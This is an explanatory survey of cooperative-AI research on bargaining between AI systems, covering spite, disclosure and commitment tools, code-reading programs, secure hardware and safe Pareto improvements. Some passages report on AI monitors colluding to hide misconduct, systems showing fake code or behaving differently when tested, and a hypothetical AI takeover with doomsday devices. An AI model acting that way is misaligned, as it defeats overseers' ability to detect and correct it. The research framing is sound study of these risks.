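Splitting the entrants into two groups gives less information about each strategy, because with 40 entrants each one meets 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders might also combine the two rankings and name an overall winner, which would restore the incentive to hurt opponents. Oesterheld suspects that spite matters little in the simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments held so far, since these give entrants few ways to hurt others without losing much themselves. He expects more opportunities in complex games, and more reason to use them when only a few entrants have a realistic chance of winning, since with two entrants ranking makes any game zero-sum.

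He writes about tournaments, but developers could apply the same idea to training by never choosing between models that have played against each other. *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others* (2026) gives this some indirect support. In its experiment, participants who competed only within isolated groups frequently acted out of spite or retaliated. When participants competed across several groups, they mostly used harm to punish free-riders, and cooperation improved. But the experiment measured responses to incentives, and training that removes an incentive may not remove a preference that a model has already acquired.

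### If alignment fails anyway

Reducing spite could matter even if developers fail to align a system. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, would rather have a misaligned system that is indifferent to people than one that is malicious. Developers may be able to influence whether a system is malicious without knowing exactly which goals it will acquire, as the earlier case of two systems trained together suggests. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* similarly proposes that if flawed training is likely to make a model seek reward in unintended ways, developers should steer it towards a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking.

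Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how a model's goals form. In the first, the model acquires a loose set of motives that help it score well, and some of these later become a lasting goal. Once the model understands how its training works, it may behave well only to protect that goal. Less rivalry early in training could then keep a desire to harm others out of the final goal, provided that developers can predict which motives a training method produces and how these will shape that goal. In the second account, the order of events hardly matters, and the final goal depends on what training rewards overall and on what neural networks learn most easily. Developers would then have to remove rewards for harm throughout training. Even this would fail if networks naturally tended towards deception, or if the goal changed in unfamiliar situations.

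One objection is that later training may erase what developers achieve early on. The evidence is mixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, the long first phase in which they learn to predict text. This suggests that early traits can last. But the models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* began with cooperative tendencies, and ordinary reinforcement learning made them exploitative. An early trait may survive later training that is neutral towards it but give way when developers consistently reward the opposite. A company that filters spite out of its early data and then spends months rewarding its model for beating rivals should not expect much protection from the filtering.

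*A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges a more general worry, that a powerful system's tendencies may be "overdetermined", meaning that several strong pressures all push towards the same trait, so removing one of them changes nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a £74,344 grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation to study part of this question, namely whether a model is more likely to acquire a goal such as spite during reinforcement learning if its earlier training data contained more behaviour that fits the goal.

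Reducing spite in an aligned system could also do harm, because rivals who believe the system has become less willing to fight may offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since rivals may not know what the system wants or may have already fixed their demands, and the concern largely disappears if the system is misaligned. They think the work is moderately more likely to help than to hurt. They aren't confident that anyone can reduce spite in a misaligned system, but some of the changes, such as scoring models on their own results, may be easy enough for developers to adopt anyway.

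## Building transparency and commitment infrastructure

A system that tolerates different standards of fairness still has to guess how much its counterpart would lose by fighting and whether the counterpart will keep its word. Some researchers hope to remove this guesswork. They think AI systems will reach agreement if they can show each other what they know and make reliable commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* cites Fearon and Powell for the underlying claim that rational agents fail to cooperate only when they have an information problem or a commitment problem. Clifton adds miscoordination as a third cause, which even perfect infrastructure would not remove.

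### What secrecy costs

In the earlier case, A makes B one final offer without knowing how much B would lose by fighting. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that B is tough and expects 45 from a fight, and a 70 percent chance that B is weak and expects 20. Offering 45 guarantees A 55. Offering 20, which only a weak B accepts, gives A an average of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62. A therefore offers 20, and they fight 30 percent of the time.

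A fight leaves A with 20 units and a tough B with 45, so it destroys 35 of the 100 units. Because B is tough 30% of the time, the two sides lose an average of 10.5 units when B's type is secret. If B could prove its type, A would offer 45 to a tough B and 20 to a weak one, and they would never fight. A's average would rise to 0.3 × 55 + 0.7 × 80 = 72.5.

That is 10.5 more than before, so A collects the whole gain. B still gets only what it could expect from fighting, because A now knows B's limit and offers no more. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that being able to disclose evidence can even leave a party worse off. Suppose A thought that a tough B and a weak B were equally likely. The low offer would then be worth only 50 to A, so A would offer 45 to either type. If B could prove its toughness, A might assume that a silent B was weak and offer it only 20. A weak B would lose 25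 units and a tough B would gain nothing, even though there would have been no risk of a fight without disclosure. Systems that expect to lose from disclosure have a reason to resist the technology.

### Full, partial and conditional disclosure

Parties have more reason to hide information when proving it would also expose something else. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country whose defences have a weak point in one of two places. Its rival won't attack without knowing which, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. But inspectors who come to measure the country's strength will also find the weak point.

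In the 100-unit dispute, suppose that hitting B's weak point gains A 10 units and costs B 15, while attacking the wrong place costs A 20. A blind attack is worth −5 on average, so A doesn't try it. For a tough B, the result depends on what it discloses:

| What B discloses | What A does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Offers 20, and they fight | 20 | 45 |
| Everything | Offers 45 and attacks the weak point | 65 | 30 |
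| Only its strength | Offers 45 | 55 | 45 |
| Everything, after A commits to pay 48 and not to attack | Pays 48 | 52 | 48 |

B would rather fight than disclose everything unconditionally, even though a fight destroys far more. Partial disclosure avoids the problem if B can prove its strength without revealing its weak point, but that may be difficult for an AI system. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the longer version of the same work, points out that a neural network may not have cleanly separated parts, so a system that shares its parameters may expose all its secrets.

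Conditional disclosure works even if B can't separate the two facts. A could commit to give 48 units to a B that proves it is tough and 23 to a B that proves it is weak, and to leave the weak point alone in either case. B discloses only after it has checked this commitment. Either kind of B then gets 3 units more than it would from fighting. A gets 69.5 on average, 7.5 more than the expected value of its gamble. The deal needs proof as well as commitment, because otherwise a weak B would claim to be tough and collect 48.

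DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem generalises this. Each party submits a device that examines the other parties' devices. If all of them are the agreed devices, they disclose their owners' private information and carry out an agreed plan. If one party submits something else, the other devices withhold that information from it and minimise its payoff. In equilibrium, the parties can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least its expected payoff under this punishment, including outcomes that waste nothing.

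The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that nobody can fake a disclosure, that each device can respond to the others, and that the parties share a trustworthy source of random numbers. The parties must also start from the same estimates of what each might be hiding, which separately trained systems may not do. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems have the required transparency and commitment ability, and they call their framework an "idealized standard". The parties must still agree on one plan, and A and B will prefer different ones.

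Some parties may be unable to prove anything. Suppose half of all tough systems lack the tools, while the other half use them. About 18 percent of silent systems are then tough, so A still offers a silent B only 20, and the tough systems without tools fight. The overall chance of a fight falls from 30 to 15 percent, which is half the benefit of equipping every tough system.

### Programs that read each other's code

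The devices in these theorems are abstract, and AI systems could implement them as computer programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. It therefore defects against an opponent whose code differs by a single space, and rival companies are unlikely to write identical code.

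Later programs respond to what the opponent will do instead of how its code is written. One of them, DupocBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two copies of DupocBot will cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though each copy needs a proof that the other will find a proof.

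Another program simulates its opponent. With a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation, and otherwise it does whatever its opponent would do against it. The small chance of cooperating outright stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this design to parties with private information. An opponent can gain slightly by cheating, because their program sometimes cooperates without checking, but the program no longer needs its partner to be an exact copy. Renegotiation programs, a form of safe Pareto improvement, would use the same ability to read code to limit the damage when the parties make incompatible demands.

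All these programs have access to their opponent's full code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs with only partial information about their opponent. They had eight simple programs play the prisoner's dilemma and varied transparency from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it gets the opponent's exact identity. They also varied the level of confidence required for a program to cooperate.

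In one version of the experiment, when programs needed to be 80 percent sure, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that had to be certain needed full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on this small set of programs, but the results suggest that better transparency tools may achieve very little until they reach a threshold, and then a lot.

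Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation mainly as a danger. Developers may have AI systems monitor one another, and systems that can read each other might agree not to report misconduct. DiGiovanni and Clifton give a milder example in the longer version of their paper, although they present it as a success. In an auction where both bidders pay their bids whether they win or lose, bidders who can disclose conditionally can agree that the one who values the prize more will bid almost nothing and the other will bid zero. This roughly doubles their expected profits but leaves the seller with almost nothing.

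Language models can already predict fairly well how simple strategies will behave from their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. More recent models would probably do better.

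Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs that their opponents could read. The agents revised their programs over ten rounds. Agents told to deceive wrote feints into their code but did not do much better than their opponents. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted to their opponents' earlier behavior.

These programs were short pieces of Python, whereas a large model's commitments may be implicit in billions of parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as "approximate interpreters" of an opponent's code. This would avoid formal proofs but allow mistakes, and an error rate of one in eight is acceptable in a game but not in an agreement to disarm. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents will understand each other's commitments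 unless their developers coordinate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different developers' commitment methods may be incompatible.

### Proving that the code shown is the code that runs

Even if system B can read code perfectly, system A can still show it the wrong code. A might let B inspect a copy that honours every treaty while a different version of A controls the weapons. Or A might show B a genuine copy but keep another system offline and start it once B has disarmed. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this true-copy problem among the practical obstacles to their proposal.

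Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, if neither player randomises, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, in which nobody reads any code. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Behavioural tests have the same weakness if a system can recognise them, because it can then act differently when it is not being tested.

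Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, though. Suppose A and B agree to split 100 units evenly and B disarms. A can show B a fake copy and take all 100 if B doesn't notice. If B notices, they fight and A gets 20. If B catches a fraction d of fakes, cheating gets A 100 − 80d on average, so A does better by keeping the agreement and taking 50 if B catches more than 62.5 percent of them. But if A could use its advantage to seize everything B owns, worth 1,000 units, B would have to catch about 97 percent.

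DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of the systems inspect each other inside a secure box, which both sides would have to trust. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to report anything the other side hasn't agreed to disclose.

Engineers already make something similar, called a trusted execution environment. It is a sealed part of a processor that protects the programs inside it from the rest of the machine. Through remote attestation, the chip gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes work on letting agents from different organisations check each other's environments without leaking sensitive data to one another or to a central verifier. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements showing that these environments slow Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 percent.

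The protection has limits. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets by observing a chip's timing or memory use. *zk-Agreements* (2025), a protocol for confidential contracts, explicitly excludes physical tampering from its threat model. That may be reasonable for two companies that rent computers from a third, but much less so for rival governments, which would own the buildings that house their chips. Attestation also doesn't show how a neural network will behave or whether its owner has another one elsewhere. It is most useful when the attested program alone controls whatever is being committed, such as the money for a payment.

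Sealed hardware can also make a system forget. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who must describe an idea to sell it, although the buyer could then use the idea without paying. With no protection, the inventor discloses nothing. It proposes that two AI agents negotiate inside sealed hardware, which deletes everything they said if they don't reach a deal. Schlegel and Sun add that forgetting could speed up bargaining, since a party that provably forgets earlier offers can't use them to build a reputation for stubbornness.

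Current language models may not make good use of this protection. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models play an inventor's agent answering a buyer, and scored how much each answer disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models had no secure environment. It rose to 0.45 when the prompt merely claimed the environment was secure, and to 0.47 when an attestation check also passed. The average fell to 0.09 when the check failed. The passed check made seven models disclose more and three disclose less.

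The bare claim therefore accounted for most of the effect. This is a bad sign for bargaining, since a dishonest rival can make the same claim just as easily. None of the models was actually running in secure hardware, and further training might fix the problem. But an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park had a similarly discouraging result. Models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had a confidential place to negotiate.

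### When more credibility means more threats

Tools that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Hammond and colleagues call credible commitment "dual-use" for this reason and warn that it could enable extortion. Clifton adds that a partial gain in credibility may be worse than none, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would solve the problem. More believable commitments could lead parties to commit to threats more often, and the losses from carrying them out could grow.

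Suppose B can bind itself to harm A by 50 units, losing 10 itself in the process, unless A pays 20. A pays if it can verify that B is bound and refuses otherwise, because it knows that nearly all the threats it can't verify are bluffs. If verification succeeds with probability v, B's expected gain from binding itself is 20v − 10(1 − v), which is positive when v is above one third.

| Chance that A can verify the threat | Does B bind itself? | Chance that B carries out the threat | Average units destroyed |
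|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | Yes | 60% | 36 |
| 90% | Yes | 10% | 6 |
| 100% | Yes | 0% | 0 |

Raising the chance that verification succeeds from 30 to 40 percent turns a peaceful relationship into a very destructive one. Further improvements reduce the destruction, but A still has to give up 20 units whenever verification succeeds. A could protect itself by refusing to look at any proof of a threat, since B would then have no reason to commit to threats. But A needs to look at proofs of promises, and a single message may contain proof of both a threat and a promise.

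Other models give different results. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the first player loses the advantage of moving first if the second player observes its move with even slight noise. If the second player is sure what the first will do, it dismisses a surprising observation as an error, so the first player can't influence it by moving differently. Such noise could weaken the incentive to race to commit first, but it would also weaken promises.

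*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) considers states that show their resolve by visibly spending money. A state that can commit to a spending plan in advance can send the signal more cheaply, but the probability of war stays the same. Whether better commitment reduces conflict therefore seems to depend on what the parties can commit to and how well others can observe the commitment. Clifton's warning is best treated as a possibility to test for each proposed tool.

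### Contracts, reputation and identity

Some infrastructure favours promises over threats by design. A contract takes effect only if both parties accept it, whereas a threat needs no consent from its target. Contracts also did best in CoopEval, the most direct comparison of cooperation mechanisms so far. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde, Cooperative AI Foundation, September 2026) describes the experiments, in which six language models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games while the researchers changed only the mechanism meant to help them cooperate.

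On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means full cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 across four social dilemmas with no mechanism to support cooperation. Contracts, which let players promise payments that depend on what each of them does, raised the average to 0.80. Mediation, in which players can let a third party choose their moves, raised it to 0.70, and playing repeatedly with the same partner raised it to 0.59.

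Reputation did much worse. Models scored 0.32 when they saw a new partner's recent record, and only 0.23 when they also saw the records of that partner's former partners, and so on back. Tewolde suggests that the extra history may have been clutter. In theory, all four mechanisms can support cooperation in these games, so the differences reflect how well the models used particular versions of them. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful models became more common, contracts, mediation and repetition all came close to full cooperation.

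These results are encouraging for commitment problems, but the models didn't have to choose between several defensible ways of dividing a prize. The contracts also changed the players' payoffs directly, so nobody had to enforce them against an armed rival.

Outside the laboratory, reputation also works only if an agent can't escape its record by returning under a new name, which is easy for software to do. Standards for agent identity, one of the aims of NIST's 2026 initiative, would help. Attestation could link a record to a particular program, but someone would have to decide whether each updated version inherits that record. Identity may also lead to misplaced trust. In a related study that Tewolde describes, models cooperated more when told that their partner was similar to them, and it made little difference whether the similarity score was meaningful or random.

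More of this infrastructure may be built. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, announced in June 2026 with several partners, invites research on infrastructure for trustworthy interaction between agents. The call draws partly on Scaling Trust, a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency that also paid for Bottazzi and Park's experiment. The programme's premise is that agents should be able to make secure contracts at scale without intermediaries. Such contracts would suit parties that share no court, but they would also remove a third party that could refuse to enforce an extortionate deal.

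Tewolde proposes "mechanism cards", based on the documents that AI companies publish about their models. A card would state what a mechanism requires, what it guarantees in theory, how well it performed in tests and which safety failures the testers saw. For a commitment tool, testers could measure how often agents use it to make threats at different levels of reliability. They would then know, before anyone deploys the tool, whether a modest improvement in reliability is likely to make conflict worse.

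## Safe Pareto improvements: making failed bargaining less costly

Most of the proposals so far are meant to help AI systems reach agreement more often, but many have side effects. A system that tolerates other standards of fairness is easier to exploit, and a tool that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Another approach is to assume that bargaining will sometimes fail and try to make failure less harmful.

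The Center on Long-Term Risk devoted a 2026 research agenda to this approach, which it considers unusually robust. Efforts to reduce conflict can backfire if they lead a system to demand more, which makes a clash more likely, or to demand less, which lets others exploit it. The Center wants to keep each system's demands the same and change only what happens when those demands clash. Researchers call such a change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). A Pareto improvement leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. It is "safe" if no party ends up worse off however they would have bargained, so nobody has to predict the bargaining.

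### A simulated war over 100 units

Suppose again that A and B have each locked in a demand for 60 of the 100 units, so they fight and get 20 each on average. If both had also committed to settle any clash by simulating the war and honouring the result, each would still have an even chance of winning the 100 units, but neither would lose 30 units in fighting, so each would get 50 on average. The simulation saves the 60 units that a real fight would destroy, without either side lowering its demand. If A had a 70 percent chance of winning, the simulated war would give A 70 and B 30 on average, compared with 40 and 0 in a real one.

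When both sides know their odds of winning a war, a lottery with the same odds works just as well. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two parties who hold such a lottery for a territory they would otherwise fight over. The Center's agenda mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as an imperfect historical precedent.

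Two sides can agree to a simulated war without accepting each other's idea of fairness. Suppose A insists on procedure X, which gives A 60 units, and B insists on procedure Y, which gives B 60. They may never agree on which procedure is right, but each only has to see that an even chance of 100 units is better than a real war with the same odds. The result depends on their relative strength, so it may well be unfair by both sides' standards.

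The loser has to hand over the prize, so both sides need the commitment tools described in the previous section. They also need to agree on what goes into the simulation. If B has a secret weapon that the simulation leaves out, B may prefer a real war. SPIs therefore mainly address miscoordination, not private information or an inability to commit.

The harder problem is keeping the demands the same, because a simulated war deters large demands much less than a real one. In the earlier calculation, locking in a demand for 60 was A's better choice only if the chance that B had also locked in was below one third. If a clash is worth 50 to A instead of 20, locking in is always better. A gets 60 instead of 50 against a flexible B, and 50 instead of 40 against a B that has locked in. In both cases, A's locking in leaves B with 10 units less, so B has a good reason to refuse the arrangement if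 it expects A to lock in.

If conflict becomes less harmful, the parties may take more risks when they bargain, just as people take more risks when insurance covers their losses. Economists call this moral hazard. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) therefore has to combine less harmful conflict with a commitment to bargain as if conflict were as harmful as before.

### The definition

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each can demand the desert or refrain, and each can raise an army or send only its leader. Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both therefore raise armies, which leaves these payoffs, with Aliceland's first:

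| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. It doesn't know what the representative will do, and may be unable to assign probabilities to the outcomes. But the parliaments can tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still a war worth −3. The representatives then weigh the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both turn up unarmed and demand the desert, an outcome that is actually worth 1 to each country. All other outcomes keep their old payoffs. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise a country could gain by sending its army.

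In symbols, let G be the original game, G′ the modified game, and Π(G) the outcome that the representatives would reach in G. Let u be the list of payoffs, measured by what the countries really care about. Then G′ is an SPI on G if

u(Π(G′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) for every player, with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if at least one player also has some chance of doing better. The certainty depends on assuming that the representatives never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side did, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if each player's payoffs in one are its payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

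The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a more general definition that doesn't require representatives. Let p be the list of strategies the parties would originally have followed, and let f be a rule for changing those strategies. Then f is an SPI if u(f(p)) ≥ u(p) for every p the parties might have started with. In the simulated war, f adds a clause about honouring the simulation to each strategy and leaves the rest unchanged.

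The same reasoning can help someone choose a game for other people to play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a choice between letting Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. Which is better depends on how they would play Chicken, which game theory doesn't determine. If one game is an SPI on another, the person choosing can pick the better one without knowing how either would be played.

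### Surrogate goals

Suppose B threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless A pays $200. The advertising would cost A's company $1,000 in sales. A now changes its goals so that it minds B burning $100 as much as it minds the advertising. B can threaten to burn the money instead, and A will be just as likely to pay. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, B still loses $100, but A's company loses nothing.

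A's new goal is a surrogate goal, which is added to draw threats away from what the principal cares about and does the principal no harm if thwarted. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which describes the goal as a meaningless "honeypot" for threats. The idea appeals to people who worry about s-risks because an AI system that cares about suffering could use a surrogate goal to redirect threats of suffering towards something that hurts nobody.

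B needs a reason to switch, especially if it doubts that A has changed. A can offer one by treating a threat to burn $95 like a threat to spend $100 on advertising. Suppose A gives in to 70 percent of threats of either kind. The advertising threat is worth 0.7 × $200 − 0.3 × $100 = $110 to B on average, and the burning threat is worth $111.50. If B switches, the company's expected loss falls from $440 to $140. This is only an approximate SPI, because the small discount could lead B to demand slightly more.

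A could do this without changing its values, by adopting a policy of responding to threats against the surrogate just as it responds to threats against the company. The Center calls this a concession-equivalent policy. But B would have to believe that A will make concessions to prevent something A doesn't mind. That is easier to believe if A really has the surrogate goal and B can verify it.

The surrogate goal has to have the right strength. If A cares too little about B burning money, B will go back to advertising. If A cares too much and gives in 90 percent of the time, the threat becomes worth about $170 and more people will make it. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. For example, B may already own advertising space, so the campaign would cost it only $60. Burning $95 is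 then a bad deal for B, and A may not know why B keeps threatening the company. A spiteful B wouldn't switch at all, because it wants the company to suffer.

One party can sometimes create an SPI on its own in other ways. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that do best if they work on the same project, although their owners prefer different ones. The first robot has an incentive to steal a resource they share, so the second guards it, which slows both down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal but have it choose between the projects as if stealing were still allowed. The second robot can then stop guarding, and both owners do better without either conceding anything on the choice of project.

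### Renegotiation

The Center's agenda illustrates another kind of SPI with an example in which two systems negotiate over the values of a superintelligent successor. If they don't agree, each will try to take over. A demands that half of the successor's values be its own, whatever happens. B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 percent, so B triggers the device.

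Suppose each system submits a renegotiation program, which keeps its original demand (50 percent for A, 80 percent for B) but adds a fallback. The program checks whether the other side's program can also renegotiate. If the other program can't, it follows its original strategy. If the other program can, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their original strategies. When that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Here both propose to attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The resulting fight may still be terrible, but it is better for both than the doomsday device.

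DiGiovanni and colleagues give a more ordinary example, in which two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, the principals never meet and both get 0. With renegotiation, the assistants can fall back on the third slot. This fallback gives neither assistant much reason to insist more often, since it is worth no more to a principal than accepting the other's favourite slot.

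### Why a party might still refuse

Even if everyone would gain from a particular SPI, each party may have reasons not to accept it. B might worry that A will demand more once a clash would be less damaging. B can protect itself by accepting the SPI only if A's program shows that A isn't demanding more than it would have if B had refused. This requires B to verify what A would have done against a different program, which is harder than verifying what A does now.

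Such a check can't protect A from a party that stays out. Suppose B refuses every SPI but can see that A is willing to use one. B might take this as a sign that A is afraid of conflict, and lock in a demand for 79 instead of 60. A would then have been better off never offering. But A's program treats parties that stay out exactly as its original strategy would have, so a tougher demand shouldn't work any better than before. Whether A accepts the SPI depends on whether it expects B to realize this.

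The parties may also insist on different SPIs. A might propose a lottery that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning the 100 units, while B insists on even odds. If neither gives way, they fight a real war. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. It brings back the disagreement about shares that the SPI was supposed to avoid. B has less to lose by giving way, though, because A's lottery is worth 40 to it and a fight only 20. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party could accept whichever SPI the other prefers, as long as no further SPI would improve on it. That prevents the fight but gives the more stubborn side the better lottery.

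### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution to the selection problem. They prove that, under certain assumptions, parties do at least as well by their own estimates if they use programs that together guarantee each of them a minimum payoff. The minimum is the worst that a party could get in any efficient outcome, one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are the first two slots and mixtures of them, so each principal gets at least 1. When two parties are dividing 100 units, the worst efficient outcome for each is that the other takes everything, so the guarantee means that neither ends up worse off than if it had surrendered completely.

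This guarantees each side only a minimum of 0, so it doesn't help in the usual version of the 100-unit dispute, where even a fight leaves each side with 20 on average. It helps a great deal if fighting is worse than surrender. Suppose a fight would leave each side with −100. Each party's program announces a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. A's set includes every outcome that leaves B with exactly 0 and A with 0 or more, and B's set includes every outcome that leaves A with exactly 0 and B with 0 or more. If the two sets contain nothing else, they overlap only where both sides get 0. The parties therefore leave all 100 units unused, and each is 100 better off than after a fight.

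A doesn't offer B a more generous fallback because that would give B a reason to hold out for it. If A were willing to fall back on an outcome that gave B 30, B might remove outcomes that A prefers from B's own set to get the 30. A fallback worth 0 to B gives it no such reason, since B could get 0 by letting A have everything. Each party's set can also depend on the other's, so A can choose to include the fallback only when A would otherwise do worse. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be stronger in general, because parties can hold beliefs that give them no reason to offer more.

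The theorem holds even if the parties are wrong about each other, as long as each chooses the program that does best according to its own beliefs. But the proof assumes that they know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs exactly, and submit their programs at the same time. It also assumes that a party includes additional outcomes in its set if doing so doesn't make it worse off.

The most debatable assumptions are about the parties' beliefs. Each must be certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If B doesn't renegotiate, A must expect B to treat A's new program just as B would have treated A's original strategy. If B does renegotiate, A must expect that adding the fallback won't lead B to withdraw outcomes that are better for A.

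The Center on Long-Term Risk lists objections to these assumptions. James Faville and Lukas Finnveden suggest that a party might avoid studying its counterpart in detail, for fear of being exploited, and rely on a crude signal such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs. It might then bargain harder against every counterpart that does. Finnveden also found that the published program offers its fallback even to a counterpart that has become more aggressive in the renegotiation, so aggression carries little risk for the counterpart. In the example above, B could hold out for a larger share knowing that failure would bring it 0 and not −100. The proof's conclusion still follows from its assumptions, but the assumption that B won't respond by withdrawing outcomes that A prefers is harder to believe. The Center thinks that a conditional offer would fix the problem, but it hasn't confirmed this formally.

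The argument also assumes that both sides commit at the same time, but in a commitment race each side tries to commit first. According to the agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption. The Center still wants to check this, since a party that moves first can influence what the other does.

### Demands that the SPI does not change

B will want some assurance that A isn't demanding more because of the SPI, and researchers have proposed two standards for this. A's demand satisfies participation independence if A would have made the same demand if B had stayed out of the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if A would have made the same demand if A had known, before choosing it, that B would stay out.

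The Center's example shows how these can differ. A demands 60 of the 100 units whether or not B takes part, so A satisfies participation independence. But A chose 60 because it expected B to take part, and would have demanded 50 if it had known otherwise. If B stays out and demands 50, the demands add up to 110, so they fight a real war and get 20 each. If nobody had thought of SPIs, both would have demanded 50 and avoided war.

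Participation independence matters because B can't weaken its position by joining if A makes the same demand either way. Together with the assumptions about beliefs, this makes SPIs attractive to each party in the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study. The Center finds the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider it important. The example gives a good reason to care about it, since promoting SPIs could still cause wars with parties that don't use them.

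Foreknowledge independence may be difficult to achieve, because expectations can affect decisions long before any negotiation. Oesterheld imagines that he will let an AI system manage his resources in 20 years, and warns that expecting it to use surrogate goals should not change many of his decisions in the meantime. A developer might likewise train a more aggressive negotiator because it expects surrogate goals to make threats harmless. One remedy is for a system to adopt the surrogate goal first and choose its demands afterwards. Because the system then has a real goal of avoiding the surrogate threats, it has as much reason to be careful as before.

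### Token games

If an SPI leaves a party's incentives unchanged, that party may not have to prove what it would otherwise have demanded. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show how this could work for two countries that both claim a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can assert its claim with a diplomatic announcement or with its navy. Instead of acting at once, each country writes "announcement" or "navy" on a piece of paper. They reveal the papers at the same time and then do whatever they had agreed in advance for that combination.

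| What the countries choose | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One chooses navy, the other announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

If both write "navy", a random draw sends them to war half the time, and otherwise they share the seaway peacefully. The agreement could have removed the war completely, but then "navy" would have become a more attractive choice. Instead, it turns every payoff v into 0.6v + 2, which leaves the relative attraction of the choices the same. A country that would have sent its navy therefore still writes "navy", and it does at least as well in every case. (The paper's own table lists −5.5 for the case where both choose navy, but this rule gives −4.)

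Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a token game, because the words mean nothing until the countries commit to act on them. Outsiders can check afterwards whether everyone kept the agreement, without reading a negotiator's code or knowing its real goals, so a court or the fear of a bad reputation could be enough to enforce the agreement. This means the SPI also works for people, whose minds nobody can inspect.

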